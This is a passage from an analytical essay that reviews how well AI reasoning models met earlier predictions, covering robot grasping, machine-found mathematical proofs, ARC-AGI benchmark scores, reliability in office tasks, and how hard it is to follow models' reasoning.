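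Most of the trouble was in gripping things. People do that without thinking, so by Kahneman's definitions it is a System 1 skill, and several more minutes of deliberation about a sock would not help much. This is the best recent evidence for Kahneman's remark that reasoning by itself doesn't get you much. Bengio made a similar point on his final slide, suggesting that an efficient System 2 needs a good System 1. Language models had acquired a good System 1 for mathematics and programming from text, and reasoning added an enormous amount in those fields, but text contains much less about how to close three fingers around a shirt.

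The control software may also be partly responsible. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts. With the same model and better control software, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 to 4 minutes.

### Mathematics and problems nobody has set

None of these lists of benefits included mathematical discovery, where the results have been most impressive. According to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*, o3 solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI, in December 2024, when no other model had solved 2%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, a harder part of the set, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

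By then AI systems were also solving problems that no person had solved. In 2026 they proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reports that Claude proved Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic calculations, and that researchers using Google's Gemini 4 Carbon proved the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's 1957 conjecture.

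Hadwiger's conjecture concerns how many slightly smaller copies of a solid shape without dents or holes are needed to cover it completely. In three dimensions, eight copies are always enough. A cube needs all eight, because a smaller cube can't cover two corners at once. Mathematicians had settled the two-dimensional version in 1955. The researchers worked with an equivalent question about how many directions light must come from to illuminate the shape's whole surface. Gemini found the argument with very little human help, and a second system built on the same model translated it into Lean so a computer could check it.

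A proof like this is certainly new, so it counts as generalisation in a strong sense. But reasoning models should do best on this kind of problem, because someone has stated it precisely and a program can confirm the answer. The Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov said of the recent proofs that people had posed all the problems, and that nobody yet knew whether AI could come up with scientific problems of its own.

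ARC Prize's organisers have reached a similar view. They think the 2026 results show that AI can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has formalised them. Faisal reports that their next test, due in early 2027, will target what they call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. None of the benefits promised in 2019 and 2020 clearly included the ability to come up with new ideas. Marcus came closest, since he wanted machines that could handle open-ended problems like the one facing the Apollo 13 crew, who had to improvise an air filter from what was on board.

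### Are the answers reliable, and can people follow them?

Ordinary office work tests Marcus's promise better than proofs or puzzles do. In one test, the company Artificial Analysis gives a model real spreadsheets and reports and asks it questions such as what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

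That figure is consistent with an average accuracy on a single attempt of anywhere from 62.5% to about 91%. The average would be 62.5% if Astra always got the same questions right and always got the others wrong. It would be about 91% if Astra had the same chance of success on every question, since 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625. A model that always failed on the same questions would be right less often but easier to work with, because a user could learn which questions to avoid. If the chance were the same on every question, the failures would be unpredictable, which was exactly Marcus's complaint.

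In either case, a careful adult with enough time would presumably do better at looking up figures in a report. So reliability in Marcus's sense is still missing from everyday work, although models now solve problems that no adult could. It also hasn't improved steadily as models have become more intelligent. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, thought GPT-6.2 Astra was cleverer than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. This is one user's opinion, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that better reasoning would make models more reliable.

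The results on explanation are also mixed. Written reasoning is much easier to examine than the millions of numbers inside a network. ARC Prize could explain why Opus 4.7 failed at the paint game only because the model had written down what it was trying to do, which a 2020 network would not have done.

But the most capable systems are becoming harder to follow again. Astra kept track of games in its own shorthand, and its score of 99.9% came from a setup that preserved what ARC Prize calls "opaque reasoning state", which outsiders can't read. An Hye-min (2026) describes a similar problem in mathematics in *수백 년 된 난제들이 무너진다*, a report for the South Korean broadcaster SBS about mathematicians who need AI's help to understand the enormous proofs that AI has produced. Booch and colleagues had hoped that slow reasoning would let a machine justify its decisions to people. A computer-checked proof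 gives people an excellent reason to believe a result, but it may not explain to them why the result is true.

The evidence on common sense is thinner because none of these tests measures it directly. In an extra trial with the simulated robot, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. This may reflect poor control of the robot rather than a failure to understand what "fragile" meant.

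### Would one missing piece explain the timing?

None of the four diagnoses predicted that supplying a single missing component would suddenly improve neural networks on every task that depended on it. Marcus proposed four steps, to be taken roughly in order, and said that even all four together might not be sufficient. He allowed for the "optimistic possibility" that reasoning would sort itself out once the architecture and the knowledge were in place. Bengio described a set of assumptions that a network would need. When Fridman asked Kahneman how difficult it would be to build a mind, Kahneman endorsed LeCun's answer that researchers can see the next mountain or two but don't know how many lie behind them.

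Chollet came closest to the idea of a single missing piece, but only after the event. He wrote in December 2024 that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation" of language models, their inability to recombine what they know when they meet a new task. If that were the only limitation, later scores should have risen together. They did not:

| Task | Low score | High score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
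| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) | Less than a year |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 90.4% (Opus 5, July 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 4 months |
| Simulated robot, loading laundry | No successes (nine models, November 2026) | – | – |

Each of the first three rows looks like a jump, but the jumps came at different times. Reasoning models had existed for eight months when o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and for about a year and a half when every model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. On MATH, however, Minerva had already reached 50.3% in 2022, before reasoning models existed, using written steps and voting but no training by trial and reward.

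ARC Prize deliberately builds each new test from tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models, so the first scores are bound to be low and shouldn't each be treated as evidence of a newly discovered defect. But this doesn't support the prediction that deliberation was the single missing piece. Most people can solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, and o3 could deliberate at length about them, so it must have lacked something else that people have, or deliberated much less well than they do.

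The second possibility seems more likely to explain most of the gains. A model can deliberate better or worse, depending on how well it chooses what to try, notices mistakes and remembers what it has learned, and a test can turn gradual improvement in these skills into an abrupt rise in score. The ARC-AGI-3 formula does this by squaring the ratio of the human player's actions to the model's. A model that finishes every level but needs 3.6 times as many actions as the human scores about 7.8%, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. If it halves its number of actions, its score quadruples to about 31%, slightly above that of Opus 5. The real models also failed many levels outright, so this example doesn't explain their actual scores, but it shows how a twofold improvement in play can produce a fourfold rise in score.

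Gradual improvement is also easier to forecast than the arrival of an unknown ingredient. In July 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, the newsletter writer Alberto extended the trend line in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and projected a nearly perfect score by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September when it could keep its reasoning, though no model had reached that score on the standard setup by early December.

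Still, something special happened in late 2024, when o3 greatly raised the records on both ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath in a single month. The two tests have almost nothing in common except that quick answers fail on them, so gains on both are what we would expect if models had acquired a missing ability. ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models, but maintained that human-level AI would need further new ideas. Letting a model retain its own reasoning was one of the things that helped most on ARC-AGI-3, but no amount of memory has yet enabled a model to do a physical chore like loading a washing machine.
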